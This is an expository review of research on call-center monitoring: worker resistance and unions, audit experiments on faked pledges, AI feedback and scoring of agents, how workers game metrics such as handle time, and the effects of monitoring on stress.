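The largest conflict in Brophy's collection took place in Rome, at a call center called Atesia with more than 4,000 operators. The company classed them as freelancers and paid them by the call, but it also set their shifts. In 2004 some of them formed a collective. Operators began to hang up after two minutes and 40 seconds, when a call had earned them the most money. The law didn't allow them to strike, but as freelancers they were technically free not to come in, so they stayed away together and crippled the center for 24 hours. A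 settlement in 2007 promised them permanent jobs and compensation. But by 2010 the company had fired every original member of the collective.

Call-center workers in India got a union in 2005, even though managers there monitored more intensively than in any other country that Holman and colleagues surveyed. The union soon had 6,000 to 7,000 members in six cities, which was few for such a large industry. Close to half the centers in the 17-country survey had collective bargaining, a works council or both, which shows that close monitoring and collective representation often exist side by side. Brophy notes that most had inherited these arrangements from the industries they served, so the figure is little evidence of whether agents can organize from scratch.

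### What the Panopticon gets right and wrong

The argument over the Panopticon conflates three claims: that managers can see everything, that agents behave as if someone were always watching, and that agents can't act together. The evidence differs greatly from one claim to the next.

By the late 1990s managers could record nearly everything an agent did on the phone. But they learned nothing from recordings that nobody played, and Woodcock's colleagues exploited a break code that could mean several things. Automated scoring largely removes the need for someone to listen to each call, but the software makes mistakes and doesn't cover what agents say to each other in the break room.

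The evidence on self-policing is mixed. Woodcock and his coworkers were careful on calls because they were recorded. Away from the calls, they watched the supervisors and chose when to resist, which prisoners in a Panopticon can't do. Brophy reports that agents elsewhere learned to recognize signs that a manager was listening. These accounts don't show how many agents complied, since Woodcock and Brophy were looking for resistance and had less reason to write about people who quietly followed the rules.

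Agents have organized under close monitoring in several countries, including at two of Fernie and Metcalf's own call centers, where managers had to negotiate with unions, so the claim that agents can't act together is false. Sewell and Wilkinson's narrower point holds up better. Monitoring produces a long record of every agent's small failings, and a manager who wants to get rid of a troublemaker can usually find something in it to use. Michael thought managers had targeted his colleague this way because the colleague was known for standing up to them.

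### What would survive full coverage

Some forms of resistance worked only because nobody reviewed most calls. In one collective example, activists in Turkey posed as customers to phone call centers and talk to the agents about organizing, according to research by Şafak Tartanoğlu that Woodcock cites. If software transcribed those calls, a manager could find them by searching for the word "union".

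| What agents did | Why it worked | Likely effect of scoring every call |
|---|---|---|
| Faked sales (Ireland) | Nobody checked most calls | Software would catch many of them |
| Pressed "transfer" to keep a call open (Australia) | The supervisor's screen showed a call in progress | Long silences would give it away |
| Talked to activists who phoned in (Turkey) | Nobody listened to most calls | Managers could search the transcripts |
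| Reset the break timer (London) | Supervisors had to check by eye | None, but closer analysis of log-ins could stop it |
| Prolonged briefings (London) | Supervisors also enjoyed the delay | None |
| Shared grievances on smoking breaks (Ireland, London) | No supervisor was there | None |
| Petitioned, voted or went on strike (several countries) | It didn't depend on secrecy | Managers could use low scores to retaliate |

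Call scoring therefore mainly threatens the resistance that agents carry out alone and in secret on the phone. Open collective action depended on agents getting to know each other, not on calls going unreviewed, so the move to home working may affect it more than AI does. Michael's campaign and Woodcock's both grew out of conversations on smoking breaks and in pubs near work. Agents who work from home can set up a group chat, but they first need to know whom to invite.

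There is little direct evidence yet on how agents resist AI scoring. Most of the examples from China and Britain, such as ignoring an emotion alert or challenging a score, are things an agent can do alone.

The frozen-screen case suggests what agents could do together. An agent whose scores have dropped can't tell on her own whether she or the software is at fault, but forty agents who compared scores might notice that everyone with a certain accent lost points in the same month. They would have to trust each other with their scores, though, and at Woodcock's center people often left before they knew each other that well.

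## Does closer monitoring improve the work?

Firms that pay for monitoring expect better or cheaper work. Monitoring could achieve this by deterring agents from cheating and slacking, or by showing agents and their trainers what to improve.

### When cheating pays

Economic models of employment usually treat the worker as a "rational cheater", who breaks the rules whenever she expects to gain more than she loses. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, wrote a version for agents who phone people to ask for donations and earn a bonus on the pledges they report. Such an agent can invent a pledge. In slightly simplified notation, she will fake one more if

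*b*(1 − *m*) > *δq*(*V* − *A*)*d* + *k*

The left side is the bonus she can expect from the fake, and the right side is what the fake may cost her:

- *b* is the bonus for one pledge.
- *m* is the share of pledges the firm checks, so 1 − *m* is the chance that nobody checks this one.
- *d* is how much one more fake raises her chance of dismissal. It grows with *m*, and is zero if the firm checks nothing.
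- *V* is the value to her of keeping the job, and *A* is the value of her best alternative.
- *q* is the chance that she would stay in the job anyway if the firm didn't dismiss her.
- *δ* (delta) is the weight she gives to the future, from 0 for someone who lives entirely in the present to 1 for someone perfectly patient.
- *k* is the cost to her conscience, in dollars.

Suppose the bonus is $2, the job is worth $1,000 more to her than the alternative, *q* and *δ* are both 0.9, and faking a pledge bothers her as much as losing 50 cents. If the firm checks 10 percent of pledges, one more fake raises her chance of dismissal by 0.2 percentage points. If it checks 5 percent, the increase is 0.1 points.

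| Pledges checked (invented example) | Expected bonus from a fake | Expected cost of losing the job | Cost to conscience | Does she fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $1.80 | $1.62 | $0.50 | No |
| 5 percent | $1.90 | $0.81 | $0.50 | Yes |
| None | $2.00 | $0 | $0.50 | Yes |

Checking barely changes the expected bonus, so in this example nearly all the deterrence comes from the agent's fear of losing the job. A colleague who would pay $3 to avoid the guilt never fakes a pledge, however little the firm checks. An agent who could get an equally good job tomorrow, or who ignores the future, fakes pledges even at a 10 percent checking rate.

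The model therefore predicts that cheating will rise when monitoring falls, starting with people who have little to lose. Many psychologists and sociologists put more weight on conscience. They think heavy monitoring can backfire, because honest people may take it as a sign that their managers expect them to cheat.

### An experiment with hidden audits

Nagin and colleagues tested the model with data from a company that raised money for nonprofits through 16 call centers. The company paid bonuses before the donations arrived, so agents could profit by faking pledges. Agents with one suspicious pledge among those checked in a given week earned about $41 a month more (roughly 5 percent of average pay) than similar agents with none.

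To catch fake pledges, headquarters phoned some donors back within hours. It classed a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or had only wanted information. The company deducted bad pledges from the agent's bonus, but it dismissed only agents with unusually many suspicious ones, since some could be bad luck.

Each check cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to do as few as he could. The company had already cut the share of pledges it checked from 25 percent to 10 percent. In June 1994 it cut the share to 5 percent at 12 centers. At the other four it raised the share to 25 percent but told agents and supervisors about only some of the bad pledges it found, so that it appeared to be checking 10, 5, 2 or 0 percent. The agents and supervisors didn't know about the experiment, which lasted 14 weeks. Partway through, the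 company changed the apparent rate at three of the four centers.

On average, the centers had about 2 suspicious pledges for every 100 that donors confirmed. When the visible rate was zero, they had about 3 more per 100 than when it was 25 percent. At 10 percent, they had only about 0.2 more. Suspicious pledges did not fall steadily as the visible rate rose, and were more common at 5 percent than at 2 percent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some checking is better than none, but much weaker evidence on how much is enough. If a visible rate of 10 percent deters cheating almost as well as 25 percent, software that checks everything may catch more cheats without preventing much more cheating.

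Bad luck doesn't explain the increase. At the center where the visible rate first fell to zero, the agents Nagin and colleagues surveyed had 81 suspicious pledges in the first week and 124 in the second, after they'd had a chance to notice the drop, while pledges that donors had changed their minds about fell from 40 to 27. This center already had a problem in the first week, when its 39 surveyed agents had almost as many suspicious pledges as the 117 at the other three centers combined. But the main estimates compare each center with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between centers.

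Agents could have noticed so quickly by talking to each other. Nagin and colleagues calculate that at a 10 percent rate, an agent who faked four pledges a week would have about a 25 percent chance of not hearing about any suspicious pledges. If three such agents compared notes, the chance that none of them had heard of any would be under 2 percent.

### Who cheated, and why

Many agents didn't respond to the lack of visible checks. At the center without them, 23 of the 39 surveyed agents did not have more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. Across the experiment, the median agent had almost no suspicious pledges, so a minority did most of the faking.

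Agents' opinions of the company help explain the difference. Before the experiment, the researchers asked them whether the company cared about them, whether it took advantage of them and whether it was a good place to work. Among agents with more favorable opinions, each suspicious pledge that headquarters did not mention to them in the first week was associated with 0.9 suspicious pledges in the second, compared with 1.6 among the other agents.

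Some of this is habit, since a person who fakes pledges one week will probably do it the next. When the researchers used only the variation caused by the audit rates and compared each agent's own behavior over the whole experiment, each unreported pledge led to about 0.7 more. The survey answers also don't prove that kinder management would have reduced cheating, because the company didn't vary how it treated people, and people inclined to cheat may also think worse of their employers.

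The model did badly on one important prediction. Agents who thought it would be hard to find an equivalent job had the most to lose and should have been the most cautious, but they responded more strongly than the others (1.3 suspicious pledges against 0.7). Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of these agents had poor impulse control and knew it made them hard to employ.

If fear of dismissal didn't hold agents back, their sharp reaction is hard to explain with the model, because cutting the visible rate from 10 percent to zero raises the expected bonus from a fake by only a ninth. Agents may have reacted sharply because people tend to exaggerate small risks but recognize when a risk is zero. A firm that wants to deter cheating may therefore get most of the benefit by making sure agents know that someone checks occasionally.

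One would also expect a good deal of cheating at this company, because many agents could earn about as much elsewhere, turnover was high, and agents typically spoke to each donor only once. A center with a more loyal staff might see less cheating when checks stop. Faking a pledge is also fraud rather than poor work, and even preventing all fraud wouldn't teach an honest agent to explain a bill more clearly.

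### Do more frequent checks raise quality?

*The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) looked at quality more directly. Its first study used three months of data from a financial company's call center, where outside assessors had scored 4,207 calls by 248 agents. They gave each call a score from 0 to 100 based on 20 items, such as whether the agent had obtained the right information. An average of 4.35 days passed between assessments of the same agent.

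Scores were 0.04 points lower for each extra day between assessments. Bhave extrapolates that agents assessed monthly would score 1.2 points lower than agents assessed daily. That is small on a 100-point scale, but about a fifth of the typical spread in scores. The estimate is uncertain because most gaps were under ten days and the margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 1.8 points. Agents with longer gaps may also have differed in other ways. For example, someone who works fewer shifts has fewer calls to assess and less practice.

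His second study covered two American call centers, where 24 supervisors reported how often they used electronic monitoring on each agent. A separate quality department scored the calls. The frequency of monitoring was almost unrelated to the quality scores, with a correlation of 0.05.

The correlation could be near zero even if monitoring helps, because supervisors may monitor their weakest agents most. Bhave tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the differences in monitoring that outside factors explain. His outside factors were the supervisor's years with the firm, general trust in people, and opinion of how useful and easy to use the monitoring system was. He estimated that each one-point increase on a five-point monitoring scale raised call quality by 2.97 points.

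The method works only if these traits affect quality solely through monitoring. That is unlikely for experience, because a supervisor with ten years at the firm probably also coaches better. With only 24 supervisors, a few unusually good ones could also sway the result. The estimated gain of 2.97 points is therefore shaky, but the correlation of 0.05 isn't strong evidence against monitoring either.

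Laboratory experiments suggest one reason results vary. Bhave recounts that electronic monitoring has generally improved performance on simple tasks but not on complex ones, and in one experiment it made people worse at a complex task. If the same holds in call centers, monitoring should help more with reading out a required statement than with resolving a disputed bill.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, pooled the results of many studies and found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with any increase in performance. This counts against the idea that people generally do better work just because someone is watching. It is compatible with the audit experiment, since a drop in fraud by a minority could easily disappear in an average. The finding doesn't prove that stating a purpose makes monitoring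 work, because firms that explain their monitoring may also manage people better in other ways.

### AI feedback for new debt collectors

The main field experiments on AI feedback used it for training. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) analyzed an early one in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, published more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. At a large financial company, 265 new employees phoned customers with overdue debts, each making 100 calls a day. The next day, each employee got an email that quoted their mistakes in five of those calls and suggested better wording.

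The company randomly assigned the agents to four groups. AI wrote the feedback for two groups, and experienced managers wrote it for the other two. Within each pair, the company told one group that the feedback came from AI and the other that it came from a manager, so it misled about half of the agents.

| Average collected per agent per day, in local currency | Told it came from AI | Told it came from a manager |
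|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager wrote the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Agents whose feedback actually came from AI collected 12.9 percent more than those whose feedback came from a manager. But agents collected 5.4 percent less when they were told the feedback came from AI, whether or not it did. Both effects apply when a firm tells its agents the truth, and agents who knew their feedback came from AI collected about 7 percent more than those who knew it came from a manager.

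The AI gave more detailed feedback. Its emails pointed out about 24 mistakes on average, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and suggested more ways to fix each one. But each manager reviewed about 110 calls a day, which leaves just over four minutes per call in an eight-hour day, including writing the feedback. A manager with fewer calls to review might have done better.

Agents who thought they were getting AI feedback trusted it less and worried more that AI would replace them. The drop in collections was clear only among agents who had been at the company for three months or less. No agent had been there longer than seven months, so the experiment can't show how veterans would react.

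Conditions were also unusually favorable. The experiment lasted a month, and the human resources department kept all decisions about promotion and dismissal, so the feedback was used only to help agents improve. Tong and colleagues report that the company limited the AI to reviewing five calls per agent per day, the same number the managers reviewed. The experiment therefore tested better feedback with the same amount of monitoring, and it doesn't show what happens when software reviews every call.

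### From three calls to every call

A more recent study, *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to full coverage. It followed 147 agents at a financial company in Western Europe through most of 2023. The agents had one-on-one training about every two weeks. Trainers used to pick three calls per agent to discuss, and both trainers and agents complained that these were often unrepresentative. The company then gave trainers software that analyzed all of an agent's calls for features such as topic, time on hold and use of filler words. Trainers decided what to pass on, and agents never saw the data directly.

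Two teams switched to the new training in May and two more in July, while a fifth team carried on as before. Average handle time in the teams that switched fell by about 60 seconds, or 9 percent, relative to the others. Agents with less than about four months' experience improved most, by 17 percent, partly because they put fewer customers on hold for long periods. More experienced agents improved by 7 percent and used fewer filler words and vague phrases.

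Customer satisfaction rose by about 5 percent as calls got shorter, but that increase is only borderline significant, and customers rated just 7 percent of calls. Handle time improved the most, but trainers were explicitly trying to get it below ten minutes. Agents under such pressure can shorten calls in ways that don't help customers.

The study has some weaknesses as an experiment. The company didn't choose the teams at random, although it said it had no particular reason for the order. Each team had its own trainer, so the result rests on four trainers who got the data and one who didn't. A change in methods by only one or two of them that summer would be enough to distort it. Fouarge and colleagues also calculated their margins of error as if the company had switched agents individually, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

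The software also analyzed the comparison team's calls, but that team's trainers didn't use the data. The gain therefore probably came from better coaching rather than from agents feeling watched.

*The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity*, a randomized field experiment with sales workers, likewise found that AI feedback helped the lowest-ranked workers. But the feedback made the top-ranked workers less productive, mostly because they became less efficient at engaging customers. AI feedback helped new or struggling workers across the studies, but the results differed for those who were already good. One possible explanation is that trainers at the European company could leave out advice that a skilled agent didn't need.

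### When AI decides the pay

Call-center trials have mostly tested AI as a training aid, but British union representatives described software whose measurements could change an agent's bonus. The closest tests of this use are experiments outside call centers.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people online to write captions for 20 pictures. Participants earned an extra dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30 percent. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT would judge their captions and others that a person would. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote 10 percent longer captions in less time. They also pasted in text for 20 percent of their captions, compared with 10 percent in the other group, which suggests that more of them got help from a chatbot or another tool.

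Whether the captions written for an AI judge were worse depends on who grades them and whether length is held constant. ChatGPT gave them lower marks on average than captions written for a human judge (6.05 out of 9, against 6.32), while human graders gave them slightly higher marks (5.07 against 4.97). Almog and colleagues conclude that quality fell, because among captions of equal length, both kinds of grader preferred those written for a human judge. But having an AI judge led people to write longer captions, and an employer who wants detail might be pleased with that.

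AI managers can also rate work more harshly than human managers do. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), participants made virtual iron pickaxes while a human or AI manager watched and set their wages based on performance. The AI manager gave lower scores and paid 40 percent less than the human managers, but the participants didn't lose motivation. They tended to find it unfair when a human manager scored them lower than they had scored themselves, but they minded this less from the AI. However, they worked for only three ten-minute rounds, while a call-center agent whose bonus shrinks every month has much longer to become discouraged or find another job.

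## How do workers game the measures?

Workers game a measure when they improve their score without doing the work any better. The caption writers who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions, apparently guessing that it would favor length. Call-center agents make similar guesses about the numbers their managers watch, and average handle time is one of the easiest to game.

Suppose an agent takes 50 calls in a day, averaging 6 minutes each, for a total of 300 minutes. Five of the calls are hard and take 20 minutes each. The next day she gets the same mix, but she transfers each hard call to another department after 2 minutes. That saves her 90 minutes and cuts her average to 4.2 minutes. To reach the same average without the transfers, she would have to save an average of 1.8 minutes per call.

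The other department can't help, so the five customers call again, and a colleague spends the full 20 minutes on each. The center now spends 310 minutes on work that used to take 300. But it counts 55 calls instead of 50, so its average time per call falls from 6 minutes to about 5.6. The agent and her manager both look more efficient, although the work takes longer and five customers have had to explain their problem twice.

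### Why a bonus for one task can spoil another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why paying for one task draws effort away from others. In their model, a worker divides her attention among several tasks and shifts it toward whichever one pays more for the next minute. Suppose a call-center agent has to be quick and solve the customer's problem, but the firm can measure only speed. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads her to put all her attention into speed, because it pays more.

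Real agents are less single-minded, and the model partly allows for this by assuming that people willingly do a certain amount of work and, up to that point, don't mind how they divide it. On a flat wage, an agent will therefore take her time with a confused caller if her manager asks her to, but a bonus for speed gives her a reason to hurry. If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the firm does best to pay a flat wage, even if it can measure speed perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a contractor remodeling a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or helpful advice.

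Often the tasks compete only in part. If the firm can measure speed exactly and can't measure problem-solving at all, the best bonus is

*p* = *s* − *kr*

- *p* is the bonus for one more unit of effort on speed.
- *s* is what that unit is worth to the firm.
- *r* is what one more unit of effort on solving problems is worth.
- *k* is how much effort the agent takes away from solving problems for each unit she adds to speed.

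If *s* is $1 and *r* is $3, the best bonus is 40 cents when *k* is 0.2 and minus 50 cents when *k* is 0.5. In the second case, the firm should discourage speed even though speed is valuable. If effort on speed also helps the agent solve problems, for instance by teaching them the computer system, *k* is negative and the bonus should be more than $1. Errors in measuring speed shrink the best bonus further, because they make the agent's pay riskier. This may help explain why commissions averaged only 10 percent of agents' pay in the American survey of 2004.

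Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss a 1992 model by the economist George Baker, in which a measure reflects the firm's interests better in some situations than in others, and the worker knows which situation she is in but the firm doesn't. In a call center, a short call is usually a good one. The agent in the invented example knows which five calls are exceptions, but her manager sees only the average.

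A firm can respond by changing the job instead of the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that it should group easily measured tasks in one job and put tasks that are hard to measure in another. A call center could pay for speed in a queue that handles only balance inquiries, and pay a flat wage to agents who handle complaints. It could also restrict the actions agents use to game the measure, for example by requiring a supervisor's approval for transfers, though that would slow legitimate transfers.

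### Tricks for each measure

The evidence that agents transfer calls early to improve their averages is weak. In *Call Analysis Deep Dive*, an undated online portfolio, an analyst describes building a program to find unusual patterns in calls at the energy supplier British Gas. The analyst reports that retraining agents at certain sites stopped them from ending or transferring calls prematurely, and that average handle time fell by 2 minutes. But if agents had been cutting calls short to improve their averages, stopping them should have made calls longer. Handle time may have fallen because the agents had also been avoiding work in other ways, or because customers who had to call back had needed longer calls.

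There is better evidence that agents hang up when it pays. At Atesia, the Rome center that paid by the call, operators hung up once a call had earned them the most it could, and they didn't need to falsify anything to do it.

Adherence depends on status codes and log-ins, which agents partly control. Woodcock's *Slammin’, Scammin’, Smokin’, and Leavin’* (2019) describes agents at his London center who sat down after a break and put their headsets on, but didn't log in until a supervisor looked along the row. Others reset their break timers. The man supervisors fired for hanging up on customers had also stretched the gaps between calls by pretending to take notes. After firing him, they took everyone else off the phones for at least half an hour to warn them against trying anything similar.

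Ireland's Employment Appeals Tribunal heard about two tricks that one company called "line hanging" and "voice mail manipulation". The company's sales agents had targets, which it regularly audited. After one audit, it investigated several members of a team and reviewed eight months of one woman's calls. It classed the time she spent on both practices as unproductive, so the tricks presumably made idle time look like work.

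Agents who are measured on sales may invent them. Mulholland (2004), in *Workplace resistance in an Irish call centre*, traced workplace conflicts like this to pay, productivity demands and increasingly intense work. According to Woodcock's account of her study, agents called faking a sale "slammin'" and used their talk time and the phone technology to do it. They described it with great amusement, but also complained of "flogging myself for nothing". The fundraisers in the audit experiment similarly invented pledges when nobody seemed to be checking.

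Agents at the London center, where the quality team's checks ruled out faked calls, discussed getting friends to buy insurance and cancel it before the first payment. Listening to the call wouldn't have exposed the trick, because the call itself would have been genuine. Woodcock doesn't report that anyone tried it. Supervisors also warned agents against "selling on cancellation", which meant persuading real customers to buy by telling them they could change their minds later. An agent who did this played down what the customer was agreeing to.

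Agents can game customer surveys if they can influence who gets one. In the European study of AI-assisted training, customers rated only 7 percent of calls. Suppose an agent takes 100 calls and gets seven ratings, six of them 5 out of 5 and one of them 1. Her average is 4.4. If she keeps the unhappy customer from getting the survey, perhaps by transferring him to a colleague, her average rises to 5. This example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often agents do this. Agents have less control over who gets a survey when centers send surveys automatically, although they could still transfer angry callers.

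### When managers join in

Managers often have their own reasons to game the numbers. The supervisors Woodcock describes, for example, got around a rule against early departures by labelling games as "training". They also kept trainees off the phones to protect their bonuses.

Managers can also influence complaint figures. The Irish telecommunications company Eircom, which trades as Eir, threatened agents with "disciplinary action" if they gave customers the complaints number or its code of practice, according to the Irish Examiner's *Judge slams Eircom for ‘disgraceful’ threat to customer care workers*. The telecommunications regulator, ComReg, prosecuted the company, and a court convicted it and fined it €7,500. The Irish Times' *Serious unprecedented and incorrect allegations Eir reacts to ComReg claims* (2024) adds that a company manual listed "trigger words" that would get a complaint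 handled quickly. Complaints without those words often went unresolved. Eir disputed the regulator's claims.

Complaints that agents don't log don't appear in the complaint figures, even though the company may have wanted to save money rather than improve a statistic. An agent who followed the company's rule would also have looked more compliant than one who helped the customer.

Targets can distort work even when nobody cheats. In *Efficiency, productivity and targets*, an ethnographic study of a British call center, Lloyd argues that the routines managers introduced to maximize efficiency created inefficiencies.

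### An experiment with rival fundraisers

These cases show that gaming happens, but not how much of it the pay system causes. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) tested this by hiring 81 people in Chicago for a single two-and-a-half-hour shift. The workers phoned potential charity donors and marked more than 6,500 contacts on paper lists.

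Each list repeated a pattern of two "cold" contacts, who had never given to the charity, followed by one "warm" contact, who had given recently. Agents reported pledges from 7.1 percent of warm contacts but only 0.6 percent of cold ones. The charity wanted new donors, so the instructions were to call everyone in order. An agent who wanted more pledges could skip the cold numbers and mark them as called. Agents didn't know that the researchers would later check which numbers they had dialed.

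Flory and colleagues randomly assigned agents to different pay schemes. The first group earned a flat $12 an hour. In the second group, each agent competed with someone on the next shift. Both earned $8 an hour, and whoever raised more in pledges got another $8. The third group had the same contest, but everyone also got a surprise raise that doubled the base wage to $16. The researchers call this raise a bonus, although agents got it whatever their results.

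An agent who skipped a number could falsely mark it as a refusal or a wrong number, which removed it from the list, or as unanswered, which left it for the next shift. In the contest groups, her rival used the list next, so Flory and colleagues count falsely marking a number as unanswered as sabotage.

| | Flat pay | Contest | Contest and surprise raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 16 | 16 | 32 |
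| Skipped a cold number and lied about it | 50 percent | 94 percent | 69 percent |
| Left a skipped number for the next agent | 31 percent | 63 percent | 47 percent |
| Removed a skipped number from the list | 31 percent | 69 percent | 50 percent |
| Pledges reported per agent | 1.25 | 2.19 | 2.88 |
| Actual donations per agent | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| Money donated per agent | $22 | $75 | $413 |

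The contest clearly increased cheating, as the multitask model predicts. It rewarded pledges but not finding new donors, the charity's other aim, so agents neglected the cold calls. The rise in sabotage is less certain. Its *p*-value is 0.077, so a gap this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time if the contest had no effect.

The percentages make cheating look more pervasive than it was, because they count anyone who did it even once. In the contest group, men skipped and misreported an average of six cold numbers and women about three, while agents across the experiment marked about 80 contacts each. Half of the agents on flat pay did it too, though they had no money at stake. They may have disliked calling strangers or made mistakes.

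Agents could have hurt a rival most by crossing out the warm contacts they hadn't called, but they did this to only 0.6 percent of those contacts. The contest also didn't clearly lead them to invent pledges, though the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase because only about a third of all reported pledges turned into donations.

The abstract says that the contest raised productivity, but the results barely support this. The contest group got eight donations and the flat-pay group got two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The strongest evidence of a gain was in reported pledges, and it was only marginally significant.

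The surprise raise appears to have reduced cheating (*p* = 0.052) and greatly increased donations. The average cost per agent rose from $30 to $50 a shift, but the charity would have recovered the increase many times over if the gain in donations was real. Flory and colleagues think agents were returning a favor.

However, a fourth group casts doubt on the size of the gain. Its 17 members could choose between flat pay and the contest, and 16 chose flat pay. They therefore earned almost exactly what the first group did, but after adjustment for factors such as the quality of their lists, they raised about $350 more per agent than the first group. The surprise-raise group raised about $296 more. Flory and colleagues suggest that just mentioning competition may have motivated the fourth group. It's also possible that the first group's 16 members were unusually bad at fundraising or just unlucky,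 which would make every other group look better by comparison.

The reduction in cheating doesn't depend on that comparison, but the experiment can't show whether the reduction would last. The agents worked for only one evening, and an employer can surprise people with a raise only once. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the surprise from that of the higher wage.

### What AI scoring changes

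Software that reviews every call can catch some of the old tricks, such as transferring hard calls after 2 minutes, leaving long silences or telling customers that they can always cancel. Some tricks can be caught without AI. Woodcock's supervisors used ordinary call statistics to catch the man who hung up on people. To tell a bad transfer from a good one, the center also needs to know whether the customer had to call again, which the recording of the first call may not show.

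In the multitask model, AI helps if it can measure work that older measures missed. If software could reliably detect whether an agent had solved the customer's problem, a firm could reward that directly. But agents can game software that detects only the usual signs of good service by producing those signs without solving the problem.

Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted questions, one of which is whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern, and an agent passes that question on 70 percent of her calls. She starts opening every call with "I understand how frustrating that must be." If the model accepts the phrase every time, her total score rises by 3 points, although she may not be listening any more carefully. A human reviewer might notice that she says it even to customers with routine requests, such as changing an address.

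Scripted talk is older than AI. Hultgren (2008) studied calls in Britain and Denmark, along with interviews and company documents from those countries, Hong Kong and the Philippines. She found that companies' rules about language strongly influenced how agents spoke. Human reviewers could also be rigid about wording, as Hannah's dismissal over "and to recap" shows. AI can apply such a rule to every call at little cost, so agents have more reason to say the expected words every time.

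The evidence that agents game AI scores is still limited and indirect. The caption writers adapted to an AI judge, but they were online workers doing a short task. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that the politeness of an agent's wording could change a model's verdict, but they had altered the wording themselves. Neither study observed call-center agents trying to raise an AI score.

Scoring every call with software could also make it easier for agents to discover what the software rewards. Suppose an agent passes 90 percent of her calls, and a certain phrase would raise that to 95 percent. If reviewers score only five of her calls a month, she can't tell whether the phrase works. But if software scores all 1,600, she can use the phrase on half of them and compare the results. The margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points, so she would probably notice a 5-point gain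 within a month. She would need to see the result of each call. Colleagues who shared their results could learn even faster, and because the same program scores everyone, a phrase that works for one agent will probably work for others.

A firm could hide the scoring rules to prevent gaming. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) found in field and laboratory experiments that complicated pay schemes hid some of the incentives from workers, who then worked harder than a fully rational person would have. If the same applies to AI scores, agents who don't understand the rules may game them less. But they would also find it harder to learn from their scores, and some might try phrases at random, hoping one raises their score.

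## When does monitoring harm workers' wellbeing?

Agents who can't tell what raises their scores may find the scores stressful. In a 2017 survey of American call-center workers, 87 percent described stress at their center as high or very high, and more than half said their work emotionally drained them every day. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) also reports that more than half had been prescribed medication for a condition related to stress or anxiety, and that 24 percent took it constantly.

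These figures may not be typical of American agents. The 2,100 respondents all belonged to bargaining units of the Communications Workers of America, the union for which the researchers wrote the report, and only about 5 percent of the agents it represented at the main employers replied. Many also had to follow scripts, dealt with abusive customers and feared layoffs, so their stress alone doesn't show that monitoring is harmful.

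### How the same number can help or hurt

Psychologists often explain stress at work with the job demands–resources model. A demand is anything about the job that takes sustained effort, such as an angry caller or a tight target. A resource is anything that helps a worker reach her goals or cope with demands, such as training, a helpful supervisor or the freedom to handle a call in her own way. According to the model, demands add to emotional exhaustion, which is the feeling of being drained by work and the core of burnout. Resources reduce exhaustion, partly by making demands easier to bear.

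Managers can use the same monitoring data to pressure workers or to help them. Suppose an agent's average handle time rises from six minutes to eight. One manager shows her the number and warns her that she could lose her job, so she now has to hurry and worry about being fired while also dealing with her callers. Another manager sees the same number, listens to a few of her long calls and notices that she spends two minutes of each looking for the refund policy. He shows her where it is, and her next calls are easier.

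Monitoring can also make it harder to deal with customers. Agents have to sound friendly even when they don't feel it, a mismatch psychologists call emotional dissonance. *Inbound Call Centers and Emotional Dissonance in the Job Demands* notes that researchers have described it as the main form of strain in call-center work. In the studies that Doellgast and O'Brady review, dissonance was higher where centers used scripts, pushed for more calls and monitored intensively, because agents had less room to handle difficult callers in their own way.

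### Content, purpose and intensity

Holman, Chissick and Totterdell (2002) distinguished three aspects of call-center monitoring. Its content includes how clear the criteria are and how quickly agents get feedback. Its purpose can be developmental (to coach agents) or punitive (to discipline them). Its intensity is how heavily agents feel monitored.

As Doellgast and O'Brady summarize the results, agents were less depressed when the criteria were clear and the feedback was prompt and positive. Agents also had less depression, anxiety and emotional exhaustion when managers used monitoring to develop them rather than discipline them.

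Holman and his colleagues expected more intensive monitoring to do harm by adding to the pressure of work. Two other studies in the same review found more depression and anxiety among agents who were monitored more intensively. In one, a second study that Holman published in 2002, the link between intensity and strain was weaker where supervisors were more supportive. The other, *Call Centers as Lean Service Environments* (Sprigg and Jackson, 2006), covered 823 call handlers in 36 centers.

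AI software that scores every call can improve the content of monitoring while also making it more intense. An agent might get clearer feedback within minutes of a call but still feel worse because she can no longer assume that a bad call will go unnoticed. A supportive supervisor could make up for some of this, but a center that buys the software to employ fewer supervisors would also be cutting that support.

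### A survey of 1,894 agents

O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) analyzed the 2017 survey in more detail in *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*. They used only the 1,894 responses from agents at six large telecommunications employers. These respondents made up 5.4 percent of the 34,959 agents the union represented there.

The survey asked agents how often they felt, for example, burned out from their work, on a six-point scale from "never" to "daily". Average exhaustion was very high, at 4.95. Agents also said how far they agreed that "metrics are reasonable" at their center and that managers used monitoring data to help develop their skills. They rated how helpful the union was with fair monitoring, training, protection from discipline and predictable schedules.

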